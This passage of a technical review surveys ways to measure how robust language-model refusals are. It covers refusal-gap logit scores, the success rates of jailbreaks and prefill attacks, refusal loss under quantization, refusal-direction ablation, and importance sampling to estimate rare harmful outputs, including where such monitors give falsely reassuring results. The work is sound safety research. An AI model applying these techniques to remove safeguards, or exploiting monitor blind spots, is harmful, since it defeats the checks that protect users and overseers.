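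The size of the gap is a much poorer guide to how robust a model is. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, had a much larger median gap than Qwen2.5-0.5B, but when Li and Liu tried eight additions on each request, at least one succeeded on 91.4% of requests for Llama and 95.2% for Qwen. The larger gap did seem to offer some protection against a weaker attack, since adding a single affirmative word succeeded 22.9% of the time on Llama and 58.5% on Qwen.

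The gap is also hard to interpret across model sizes. Within each family, it grew roughly linearly with layer width, but some individual tokens could also move it further in larger models. The success rate of the eight additions fell from 95.2% on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 37.9% on the 72-billion-parameter one. On Llama models, it fell only from 91.4% at 1 billion parameters to 83.3% at 70 billion. A wider gap in a larger model is therefore weak evidence that the model is safer.

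### Openings that lead to no harm

A response can open by agreeing to a request and still contain nothing useful. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) tested a standard attack that tries to make the model begin with an affirmative opening. The test covered four models and 50 harmful requests, with four runs for each. An attack counted as successful only if the response was complete, realistic and on topic.

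| Model | Successful attack | Direct refusal | Incomplete response | Unfaithful response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

An incomplete response might agree to help and then stop. An unfaithful one might be vague, unrealistic or a joke, such as the gardening advice one model gave when asked about planting a bomb. Gemma-2 hardly ever refused outright, yet it gave slightly fewer harmful responses than Llama-2, which refused most of the time.

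Making the affirmative opening more probable did not make the attacks more successful. Direct refusals became rarer, but incomplete and unfaithful responses replaced them, and more than 80% of the attacks still failed. Zhu and colleagues then prefilled the opening, which is equivalent to giving it a probability of 100%. This eliminated direct refusals but hardly raised the success rate.

Different prefills may explain why that result seems to conflict with the 42 to 57% that Qi and colleagues measured. Qi and colleagues used the first tokens of real harmful answers, while Zhu and colleagues used a sentence that only agreed to the request. The judges may also account for some of the difference. When Zhu and colleagues labelled 800 responses by hand, they found that existing judges often counted incomplete and unfaithful responses as harmful. On Gemma-2, the true success rate was about 10%,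 but the judges' estimates reached nearly 40%.

Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models to correct themselves after an affirmative opening. If so, that is another reason a falling refusal score may not mean more harm. A gap based on "Sure" can also miss compliance that opens with another word, since Llama-3 rarely starts with "Sure" and often starts with "Here". When they aimed the attack at openings chosen for each model and request, its success rate on Llama-3 rose from 12.8% to 54.6%.

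In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) directly target the probability of a harmful response instead of the usual fixed affirmative opening. At each step, their attack generates a few responses, scores them with a judge and adjusts the prompt to make the more harmful ones more likely. They call the usual objective "inconsistent", because improving it does not necessarily make the attack stronger. In one of their examples, an attack gave the affirmative opening a probability of over 60% on a Gemma model, but the model then completed the response harmlessly.

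On 200 requests, the new objective raised the attack success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B, and from 2% to 23% on a version of the model with an added defence called circuit breakers. A developer who tested the defended model only with the usual objective would have thought it almost unbreakable. But the same judge guided the attack and scored its results, and it was one of the judges that Zhu and colleagues found to overcount. Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in a random sample of responses, but some of the increase could still be due to judge error.

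In one attack on Llama 3 8B, a sampled response first became harmful at step 7, and the greedy response at step 17. After that, the probability of the affirmative opening fell while the sampled responses became more harmful. The sampled response gave an earlier warning than the greedy one, as the early-warning hypothesis would predict, but this is a single example, and its steps are changes to a prompt, not training updates. In other attacks, the model refused in its first sentences and then answered the request.

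### Predicting the outcome of one response

A score that continues past the first token might avoid some of these errors. Park and colleagues call their version, which compares listed compliant and refusing words at every token, Temporal Logit Observability. The margin at position t in the response is:

S_t = mean of the 10 highest compliance logits − mean of the 10 highest refusal logits

A positive margin favours compliance, so its sign is the opposite of the refusal gap's. The experiment covered four models (Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma) and three types of attack: a conversation that builds up to the request over several turns, an optimised string added to the request, and a fictional scenario. Each of the 12 model-attack pairs had 60 harmful requests, giving 720 responses, all generated with greedy decoding.

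The average margin over the first five tokens predicted attack success with an AUC of 0.771. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attack scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The margin before the response began was less predictive, with an AUC of 0.680. A baseline using refusal keywords reached 0.748, and its 95% confidence interval overlapped with that of the five-token margin. The logits therefore added little accuracy over the keywords, but they can provide the signal before the response is finished.

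The combined figure also hides large differences between the models:

| Model | Several turns | Added string | Fictional scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.918 (3 successes) | 0.964 (5) | 0.750 (33) |
| Mistral | 0.708 (3) | 0.827 (34) | 0.634 (48) |
| Gemma | 0.696 (11) | 0.693 (20) | 0.719 (23) |
| Qwen | 0.520 (24) | 0.550 (46) | 0.627 (35) |

The highest Llama scores are based on only three and five successful attacks. On Qwen, the margin was close to useless for two of the three attacks. Its relationship to Qwen's internal refusal direction was also reversed under two of the three, so it rose where it should have fallen. Park and colleagues attribute this to their fixed English word lists and suggest choosing the words separately for each model.

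Raw margins can mislead even within one model. Before the response began, Qwen's average margin was +12.0 in the multi-turn attack and +7.1 with the added string, which suggests that the multi-turn attack should work better. In fact it succeeded 40.0% of the time, and the added string 76.7%. To correct for differences like this, Park and colleagues calibrate the margin against two reference groups:

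relative position = (successful attacks − all harmful requests) / (harmless requests − all harmful requests)

Each term is an average margin, and the harmless requests have the same format as the attack. A value of 0 means that successful attacks look like the average harmful request, and 1 means that they look like harmless ones. Measuring this value both before and during the response distinguishes attacks with similar success rates. Llama and Qwen had clearly different values under the fictional scenario, although the scenario succeeded 55.0% of the time on one and 58.3% on the other. But as the success rate approaches 100%, successful attacks make up nearly all the harmful requests, so the value shrinks towards zero. A monitor based on this value would therefore lose its signal as the model stopped refusing.

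The rule for cutting off responses, described earlier, did not stop any of the successful multi-turn attacks on the four models. It also wrongly cut off responses to 46.0% of harmless requests written in the same format as an attack. An extra check on the margin before the response reduced this rate to 12.6%.

These results concern the outcome of a single response, not whether a model's refusals weaken with further training. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if further training raised every margin by 3, even though the model would have moved towards compliance.

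## Why can behaviour jump while probabilities move smoothly?

The early-warning hypothesis holds only if a model's probabilities shift gradually while its behaviour stays the same, before the behaviour changes suddenly. Since 2022, researchers have debated a similar pattern in abilities that seem to appear all at once as language models get larger. In some cases a continuous measure of the ability was already improving before the jump, but in others that measure jumped too.

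### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, where accuracy rose sharply. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture might be the reason. PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model with the same general architecture, later scored above chance.

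To check whether models were improving before their accuracy rose, Wei and colleagues measured cross-entropy loss on six tasks. This loss falls as the correct answer becomes more probable, and it fell even among small models whose accuracy was still near random. The early-warning hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the loss did not indicate the model size at which accuracy would start to rise.

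### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring creates many of these jumps. Suppose a test counts an answer as correct only if all 50 of its tokens are right, and each token has the same independent chance of being right.

| Accuracy per token | Log-probability of the whole answer | Chance that all 50 tokens are right |
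|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −5.3 | 0.5% |
| 0.93 | −3.6 | 2.7% |
| 0.96 | −2.0 | 13.0% |
| 0.99 | −0.5 | 60.5% |

Accuracy per token rises in equal steps and log-probability rises in nearly equal steps, but the success rate goes from almost zero to more than half. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 100 questions and a success rate of 0.5%, there is a 60% chance of seeing no successes, in which case the model appears to lack the ability.

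Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, and the improvement looked much smoother. They also found that with more test questions, the smaller models were better than chance even on the all-or-nothing score.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) question this explanation in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate. They find it strange to grade arithmetic by counting wrong tokens. If a model answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also object that some of the smoothness comes from plotting accuracy on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. Log-probability scores for refusals also make large changes look small, so they are a poor guide to how much harm to expect.

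### Jumps that survive smoother scores

Some jumps remain even when researchers look at probabilities, so all-or-nothing scoring is not the whole explanation. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report such jumps in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints of the three main ones, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 12 tasks. On eight tasks, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematics word problems, all three models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

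For the exam questions, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer and still found the tipping point. Tracking that probability would therefore have given no more warning than tracking accuracy. The pretraining loss was falling throughout, but to use it as a warning, a developer would have needed to know in advance that the tipping point was at 2.2.

Another measure did improve before the tipping point. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. But it can fall without the model learning any answers. On four-option questions, a model that puts 100% on a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that puts 25% on every option scores 0.75, although neither does better than chance at picking the right answer. A refusal score could similarly move early because the model had become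 less certain in general, with no change in which response it favoured.

Models of the same size can also perform differently depending on the random seed used in training. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition, with different random seeds. Near the size where the ability appeared, the runs formed two clusters, one that failed and one that succeeded. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with size, but a developer who trains one large model has only one run, which may fall in either cluster. In related tests on exam questions, the clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous score based on the loss per token.

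### The probability of the wrong answers

Accuracy may not rise smoothly even when the probability of the right answer does. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), by Schaeffer and colleagues, examines this for multiple-choice tests. The log-probability of the correct answer tracks training compute closely, but the relationship with compute weakens when that log-probability is converted into accuracy. This is mainly because accuracy also depends on how much probability the model gives the specific wrong answers on the test.

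Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 30% and the most probable wrong answer 25%, with the rest on other text. A larger model gives them 35% and 40%. The correct answer has become more probable, but the larger model picks the wrong one. To predict accuracy, a researcher also has to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers.

Under greedy decoding, a fall in the refusal-opening probability from 60% to 45% doesn't change the response if the most likely complying opening then has a probability of 10%, but it does if that opening has 50%. This is a reason to prefer the refusal gap, which includes the competing token, for predicting when a greedy response will switch.

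Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, try to recover some of the lost predictability by using more of the model's output. They feed a model an expert's written solution to a problem and record its predictions at every token, such as how uncertain it was and whether the expert's token was among its top five. From these records they compute 80 scores that differ in what they measure and which tokens they weight most. They used these scores to rank 18 models on six difficult reasoning tests. A weighted combination had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' true performance on tests left out of the fitting, compared with 0.36 for the loss on ordinary web text. The best single score, chosen with full knowledge of the results, averaged 0.62. When they forecast accuracy later in training, across an 18-fold range of compute,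 their method had about half the error of the alternatives.

A developer could build something similar for refusals by feeding a model harmful responses instead of expert solutions. But Patel and colleagues fitted their combination to models and tests with known results, so the refusal version would need earlier models whose probabilities of responding harmfully are already well measured.

### From abilities to refusals

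The 50-token example applies only loosely to refusals. A harmful response does not have to match a fixed text, and the first few tokens usually determine whether a model refuses, so the model does not have to get a long chain of tokens right. Multiplying token probabilities matters more when the judge counts a response as harmful only if a long set of instructions is complete and correct. In that case, a jump might reflect growing ability as much as weakening refusals.

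What does carry over is the threshold, as in the earlier example with two openings.

The analogy with pretraining loss is weakest across model sizes. Pretraining loss falls predictably with size partly because developers train every model in a series for the same objective on similar data. But they apply safety training to each model separately. They may give the largest model more refusal examples because it is the most capable, or change the method between one size and the next. The results may therefore not change smoothly with size, and any trend could end with the next change in method.

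The measurements described earlier give little support for any forecast from small models to large ones. Kapoor and colleagues saw no difference between two sizes of Qwen2.5. Li and Liu measured wider refusal gaps in larger models, but these did not reliably make attacks fail.

Checkpoints of one model are better for seeing gradual change, but they can miss it if the developer saves them too rarely. If the refusal gap falls from 6 to −1 over 400 steps between two checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart, the probabilities will appear to jump along with the behaviour.

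### A margin with noise added

Compressing a model can test the idea of a hidden margin without further training. The most common method, quantization, stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. This rounds each number slightly, and the rounding errors change the logits.

Suppose a model favours refusing over complying by a margin m, and compression adds a random amount to that margin. If the random amount follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the greedy response flips whenever the amount is below −m:

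P(flip) = Φ(−m/s)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The chance of a flip is 50% when the margin is zero, 15.9% when it equals s, 2.3% at 2s and 0.13% at 3s.

A steady drift in margin can produce a sudden change in behaviour. With s fixed at 2, compression would eliminate about 0.4 of 300 refusals in a model whose margins are all 6, about 7 at a margin of 4, and about 48 at a margin of 2. All three models refuse every request before compression.

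The distribution of margins across requests also affects how suddenly behaviour changes. The next table compares two invented models, each with an average margin of 5. In one, every request has a margin of 5, while in the other, the margins are spread evenly from 0 to 10.

| Noise (s) | Flips, all margins 5 | Flips, margins spread from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | practically none | 2.0% |
| 1 | 0.00003% | 4.0% |
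| 2 | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 15.9% |

In the model with spread-out margins, some requests are always close to a tie, so flips appear early and double when the noise doubles. In the other model, no requests flip for a long time, and then many flip together. A probability score is most useful in the second model, because the early flips in the first already give a warning. The average margin does not distinguish the two models, so a monitor should also report the lowest margins.

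### Predicting ordinary decisions

Most tests of this formula concern decisions other than refusals. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tested it on reward models, which developers use to score responses in preference training. The margin is the difference between the scores of two responses, and a flip means the compressed model prefers the other response. The researchers estimated s from half of 2,985 comparisons and used it to predict the flip rate in the other half. The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations of model and compression method.

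It did worse on ordinary language models acting as judges. In two of six cases it predicted too few flips, because some decisions flipped even though their margins were three to five times s, which would almost never happen under a normal distribution. For a safety monitor, predicting too few flips is worse than predicting too many, since it would make a model look more robust than it is.

The margin was much better at predicting which decisions would flip than how many. Ranking the reward models' comparisons by margin alone gave an AUC of 0.927, and the normal distribution added nothing to that ranking. Counting the flips in a sample of 200 problems and assuming the same rate elsewhere predicted the overall rate more accurately than the formula did, with an average error of 0.99 percentage points against 2.35. But when Shewale and colleagues moved to a different set of problems, the count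 was off by 3.40 points and the formula by only about 1, because the formula uses the new margins while the count assumes the old rate.

*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports a closer fit for two diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of left to right. Averaged over margins, the normal curve came within 0.1 percentage points of the observed flip rates on one model and 0.8 on the other. However, the fit used the same data to set s. A value of s chosen before the compression method was known gave flip probabilities that were too high.

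Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often the most probable next token changed in 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. This flip rate was close to the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in every token's probability. The median ratio between the two was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. So if compression moves 3% of the probability at an average position, about 3% of the greedy choices change. Felicio attributes this to near ties, where the margin between the top two tokens is close to zero. For small disturbances, the flip rate is roughly the density of margins at zero multiplied by half the typical shift, because only about half of the shifts are towards the tie and can cause a flip. In the measurements at near ties, the median share of shifts towards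 the tie was 50.4%.

This relationship depends on the kind of damage. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed a small model that chooses between named options, either by rounding its weights or by deleting whole layers. They used a version of the formula in which compression can also rescale every margin and shift it by a constant. They fitted this version to half of their test items and used it to predict flips in the other half.

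| Model and change | Predicted flips | Observed flips |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 0.6 billion parameters, 4-bit (Shewale and colleagues) | 11.8% | 7.5% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters, 4-bit (same study) | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Language model as judge, 3 billion parameters, 4-bit (same study) | 23.6% | 37.6% |
| Option-choosing model, 4-bit (Khan and Tiwari) | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Option-choosing model, 3-bit (same study) | 13.7% | 15.3% |
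| Option-choosing model, top 4 layers deleted (same study) | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Option-choosing model, top 8 layers deleted (same study) | 11.6% | 2.4% |

The predictions for rounding had a typical error of at most 1.3 points, but the predictions for deleted layers were far too high. Deleting the top seven layers cut the model's average confidence in its answers from 92% to 35% but changed only about 1% of its decisions. A monitor based on the probabilities would have raised a false alarm.

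Khan and Tiwari also found that rounding lowered the margins by a constant amount, 0.43 at 4 bits and 1.23 at 3 bits, in addition to adding noise. Such a shift can matter more than the noise. With a margin of 4 and s equal to 2, the chance of a flip is 2.3%, but a downward shift of 2 raises it to 15.9%. Fine-tuning is likely to produce a larger shift because its steps push the model towards particular responses instead of disturbing it at random.

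The choice of test items also matters. On questions like those in its training, only 4% of the option-choosing model's margins were below 1, and 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of its decisions. On unfamiliar questions, 59% of margins were below 1, and rounding changed 21.4% of decisions. Refusal margins are presumably large on blatantly harmful requests, so testing on those could make a model look far more stable than testing on borderline ones.

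Flips may also be more likely to make a rare error common than to create a new one. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on customer-service tasks. One model tried to use unavailable tools 649 times before compression and 1,646 times afterwards, and only three of the later calls named a tool it had never wrongly tried before. The margin account predicts this, since noise mostly promotes whichever option was already a close second. The evidence is indirect, because the study did not record token probabilities. A related model with almost the same initial error rate made only 1.05 times as many errors after compression, so the initial rate did not predict how much errors would grow.

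### Refusals after compression

Compression can make a model comply with requests it used to refuse. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) compressed the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, but not the weights. They measured how many of a model's original refusals turned into compliance, using greedy decoding and 520 harmful requests.

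| Model | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2% | 17.1% | 79.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3% | 80.6% | 79.6% |

Several models barely changed until one particular bit was removed, then lost most of their refusals. Xu and colleagues attribute the sharpest collapses to narrow refusal margins. The table cannot confirm this because it contains only counts of changed responses, and a proper test would need each request's margin before compression.

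A rough calculation suggests that random noise alone cannot explain the observed flip rates. Removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding error. If every request had the same margin, Llama's 0.8% flip rate at 4 bits would correspond to a margin of 2.4 times s. Doubling the noise with each bit removed would then give 11.5% at 3 bits and 27.4% at 2 bits, compared with the observed 1.7% and 58.1%. If the margins were spread out evenly, the flip rate would double each time, to about 1.7% and then 3.3%, which matches the 3-bit result but is far below the 2-bit one. The noise in the final logits may grow faster than the rounding error, since errors accumulate through the layers, but zero-mean noise between two openings cannot flip more than half of the refusals, however large it gets. Rates of 80 or 90% require a consistent shift away from refusing or a more general breakdown.

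There are signs of both. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B lost more than half of its refusals on one set of unsafe prompts, but it also went from refusing 2.0% of the safe prompts to refusing 85.2%, so its refusals no longer distinguished unsafe prompts from safe ones. In Qwen, most of the damage came from the cache for the first two layers. Keeping that cache at full precision cut the loss of refusals at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9%.

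Larger models were sometimes more robust. At 4 bits, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small lost 0.2% of its refusals, compared with 15.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. This is consistent with Shewale and colleagues' finding that, in reward models, the share of decisions with margins below twice s fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% at 8 billion. But under heavier compression to 2 bits, even the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 lost 98.4% of its refusals.

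*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) looked for warning signs in models with compressed weights. In nine combinations of model and compression format, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary text stayed stable or improved. Three internal measurements failed to separate the dangerous versions from harmless ones: the change in first-token entropy (how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible first tokens), how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, and the angle of the refusal direction, which hardly changed in any compressed model.

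This is a negative result for entropy but not for the refusal gap, because entropy doesn't depend on which token is favoured. A model that assigns 90% probability to refusing and 10% to complying has the same entropy as a model with those numbers reversed.

The wording of the refusals was more informative. The dangerous versions tended to stop using their usual refusal phrases and open in more varied ways. An index based on four features of this wording flagged all nine of them and one borderline case, while rating 23 of the 45 compressed versions as low risk. The change in the refusal rate caught eight of the ten. Kadadekar chose the index's cut-offs using these same models, so the index may do less well on new ones. A refusal-opening probability based on a model's usual phrases should register the same change in wording, perhaps before it is visible in the text, but Kadadekar did not test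 this.

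## How can a harmful output that almost never appears be measured?

A tester who sees 300 refusals in a row has learned less than it might seem. If a model's harmful probability for a request is p, the chance of seeing no harmful response in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 sampled responses to a request include no harmful ones, the tester can be 95% confident that the harmful probability is below about 1%, but it could be 1 in 200 or 1 in 2 million. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean samples, and 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If the 300 samples instead come from 300 different requests, the same bound applies to the average harmful probability across those requests, and the tester learns almost nothing about any single one.

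Tracking a change in the rate is even harder. If 10,000 samples contain ten harmful responses, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. If further training doubles a rate from 0.01% to 0.02%, a tester needs about 180,000 samples at each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Rates this low matter because so many people use these models. Angell and colleagues point out that a model with a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful response will give about one a day if it handles a million requests a day.

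### Ten thousand responses to each request

Angell and colleagues tested how much a single greedy response misses. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, sampled 10,000 responses per request from each model at a temperature of 1, and had a judge score all of them, more than 3 million per model.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
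|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column shows the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer at least once. For Llama-3.1-8B this was 74.0%, but some of those requests may have received only one harmful answer in 10,000 responses.

The safety ranking of the models also depended on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied under greedy decoding. With small samples, Llama responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request, and by 10,000 Llama was ten points worse.

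With this many samples, even a very accurate judge can inflate the count. If a judge mislabels one refusal in 10,000, a model that never complies will appear to comply at least once on about 63% of requests. But only 17.9% of requests had any hit on Olmo, so the judge probably mislabelled no more than about one in 50,000 of Olmo's refusals. Unless it mislabels the Llama and Qwen models' refusals much more often, most of the requests counted against those models did get a harmful response.

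### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling needs fewer samples because it draws them from a different model, one that responds harmfully more often, and then corrects for the difference. Call the original model P and the less safe one, known as the proposal, U. Multiplying and dividing each term in the earlier sum for the harmful probability by U(y | x) gives:

Q(x) = Σ U(y | x) × [P(y | x) / U(y | x)] × h(y, x)

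This is an average over responses drawn from U. A tester can therefore sample k responses from the proposal and compute:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ wᵢ × h(yᵢ, x), where wᵢ = P(yᵢ | x) / U(yᵢ | x)

The weight wᵢ reduces each harmful response's contribution in proportion to how much the proposal U inflates its probability. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions, as long as U gives some probability to every harmful response that P can produce.

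Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times and the proposal does so half the time, with each harmful response exactly 5,000 times as likely as before. Each harmful response then has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. The tester sees about 250 harmful responses in 500 samples from the proposal, and 250 × 0.0002 / 500 gives the correct rate of 0.0001, with a standard error of about 4.5% of that value. Plain sampling would need 5 million responses to be as precise.

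The actual reduction in samples is much smaller because the weights are uneven. A response's weight is the product of one ratio for every token, so small differences between the two models multiply. If the logarithms of these ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the tester needs about 2.5 times as many harmful samples for a 10-token response as with constant weights, and about 8,100 times as many for a 100-token response. A good proposal therefore complies often but otherwise assigns token probabilities close to the original model's.

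Angell and colleagues built such proposals without any training. They averaged a model's internal activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference as the refusal direction. They then removed part of this direction from the activations at every layer while the model wrote its response:

new activation = h − λ × r × (r · h)

Here h is the activation, r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and λ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete removal). A higher λ produces more harmful responses but also moves the proposal further from the original.

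Two adjustments keep the proposal close to the original model. One blends the steered and original models' next-token probabilities, so every token the original could produce remains possible. The other samples only the opening tokens from the steered model and the rest from the original. Every ratio after the opening is then 1, so the weight depends only on the opening. This suits models with shallow safety alignment, which tend to continue harmfully once they have begun to comply.

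The researchers chose λ, the blend and the switching point by generating responses to a tenth of the requests with random settings. They picked the combination that gave the highest probability to the harmful responses, counting each according to its weight, and used that one proposal for every request.

These estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for invented facts, and it helped most when the behaviour was rarest.

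The comparison left out requests for which all 10,000 plain samples were safe, so it could not check the smallest estimates. One of these put Phi-4's probability of responding harmfully to a request at 5 in a trillion, which may be right but is too small to confirm by plain sampling. The high estimates have better support. In a test of 100 requests with 100 plain samples each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the original wordings, but to 61% of the rewordings with the highest importance-sampling estimates. The figures were 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 5% and 31% for Phi-4.

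Estimates for individual requests can also help predict the risk from new ones. If F is the share of test requests whose probability of a harmful output is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n similar new requests exceeds that threshold is 1 − F^n. For example, if 1% of requests exceed the threshold, the chance for 100 new ones is 63%. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to accurately predict this chance for the other 70%. Jones and colleagues had earlier made similar forecasts from the probabilities of fixed texts. But the calculation assumes that users send the same kinds of requests as the tester.

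### Routes the proposal rarely takes

Importance sampling can fail badly without any visible sign when the original model has a way of responding harmfully that the proposal seldom uses. Suppose there are two routes to harm for some request:

| Route | Probability, original model | Probability, proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.000002 |
| Refuses first, then answers | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

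The true harmful probability is about 1 in 10,000, almost all of it from the second route. A tester who draws 1,000 samples from the proposal has a 99% chance of never seeing that route. The estimate is then about 1 in a million, a hundred times too low, and repeating the test gives nearly the same answer. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single response with a weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 1%, a hundred times too high. These errors average out, so the method is unbiased, but a developer who runs it once will almost certainly get a falsely reassuring estimate.

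This could easily happen during further training. A proposal built by removing the refusal direction is good at producing immediate answers. If fine-tuning teaches the model to add a disclaimer and then answer, the estimate might hardly change while the true probability rises. Mixing the original model into the proposal keeps the disclaimer route possible but does not make it common. Drawing some plain samples gives partial protection, because 3,000 of them have a 95% chance of revealing any route with a probability of at least 0.1%, though they could still miss a rarer one.

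Some newer methods don't need a separate unsafe model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and periodically shifts more of the sampling to partial responses that seem more likely to end in harm. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) treats a small probability as a product of larger ones. For instance, an event with a one in a million probability could be divided into six stages of increasing severity, each with a one in ten chance of following from the last. The method estimates the probability of each stage separately and does not need the model's weights.

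In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) take a random walk through complete responses, favouring those with the property of interest. Their experiments are less directly relevant to refusals because they measured the readability of text from a small model trained on children's stories.

All three need a way to tell that a response is getting closer to the rare event. That may be difficult when a model goes from refusing to complying in a single token, and the estimate could again leave out harmful responses that look safe until late.

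### Adding up the likeliest continuations

Kapoor and colleagues' method, bounded continuation analysis, builds a tree of the ways a response could begin instead of sampling responses at random. At each point it keeps the most probable next tokens until they cover 99% of the probability, but never more than two. Repeating this for eight tokens gives at most 2^8 = 256 beginnings. The probability of each one is the product of its token probabilities. A judge labels every beginning as harmful or safe, and the score is the total probability of the harmful ones.

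This is how they found the hundredfold spread described earlier among four models with no harmful greedy responses. Mistral's score on plain requests was about 50 times that of the two Qwen models. But when the researchers applied 18 jailbreaks and took the highest score for each request, Mistral averaged 0.782 and the Qwen models about 0.906. At least one jailbreak worked on every request for all three models, so they had the same attack success rate. A monitor that used only plain requests would have missed the Qwen models' weakness to jailbreaks.

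The probability of the discarded tokens goes into an "unknown" category, so the score is a lower bound on the chance that the first eight tokens look harmful. The unknown share depends on how the model spreads its probability. If the kept tokens always cover 99%, at least 0.99^8 = 92% of the probability stays in the tree. If the top two tokens cover only 90% at each step, 43% stays. With a score of 0.2%, the true value could then be anywhere from 0.2% to about 57%. Testers should therefore report the unknown share next to the score.

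Pruning also makes the score miss the rarest harmful outputs. In the earlier model with two possible openings, a refusal gap of 6 gives the refusing token a probability of 99.75%. Because this is above 99%, the tree drops the complying token and the score is zero. At a gap of 4, the refusing token has a probability of 98.2%, so both tokens stay and the score can jump to 1.8%. The complying token must therefore reach a threshold probability before it affects the score, although this threshold is much lower than the one for greedy decoding.

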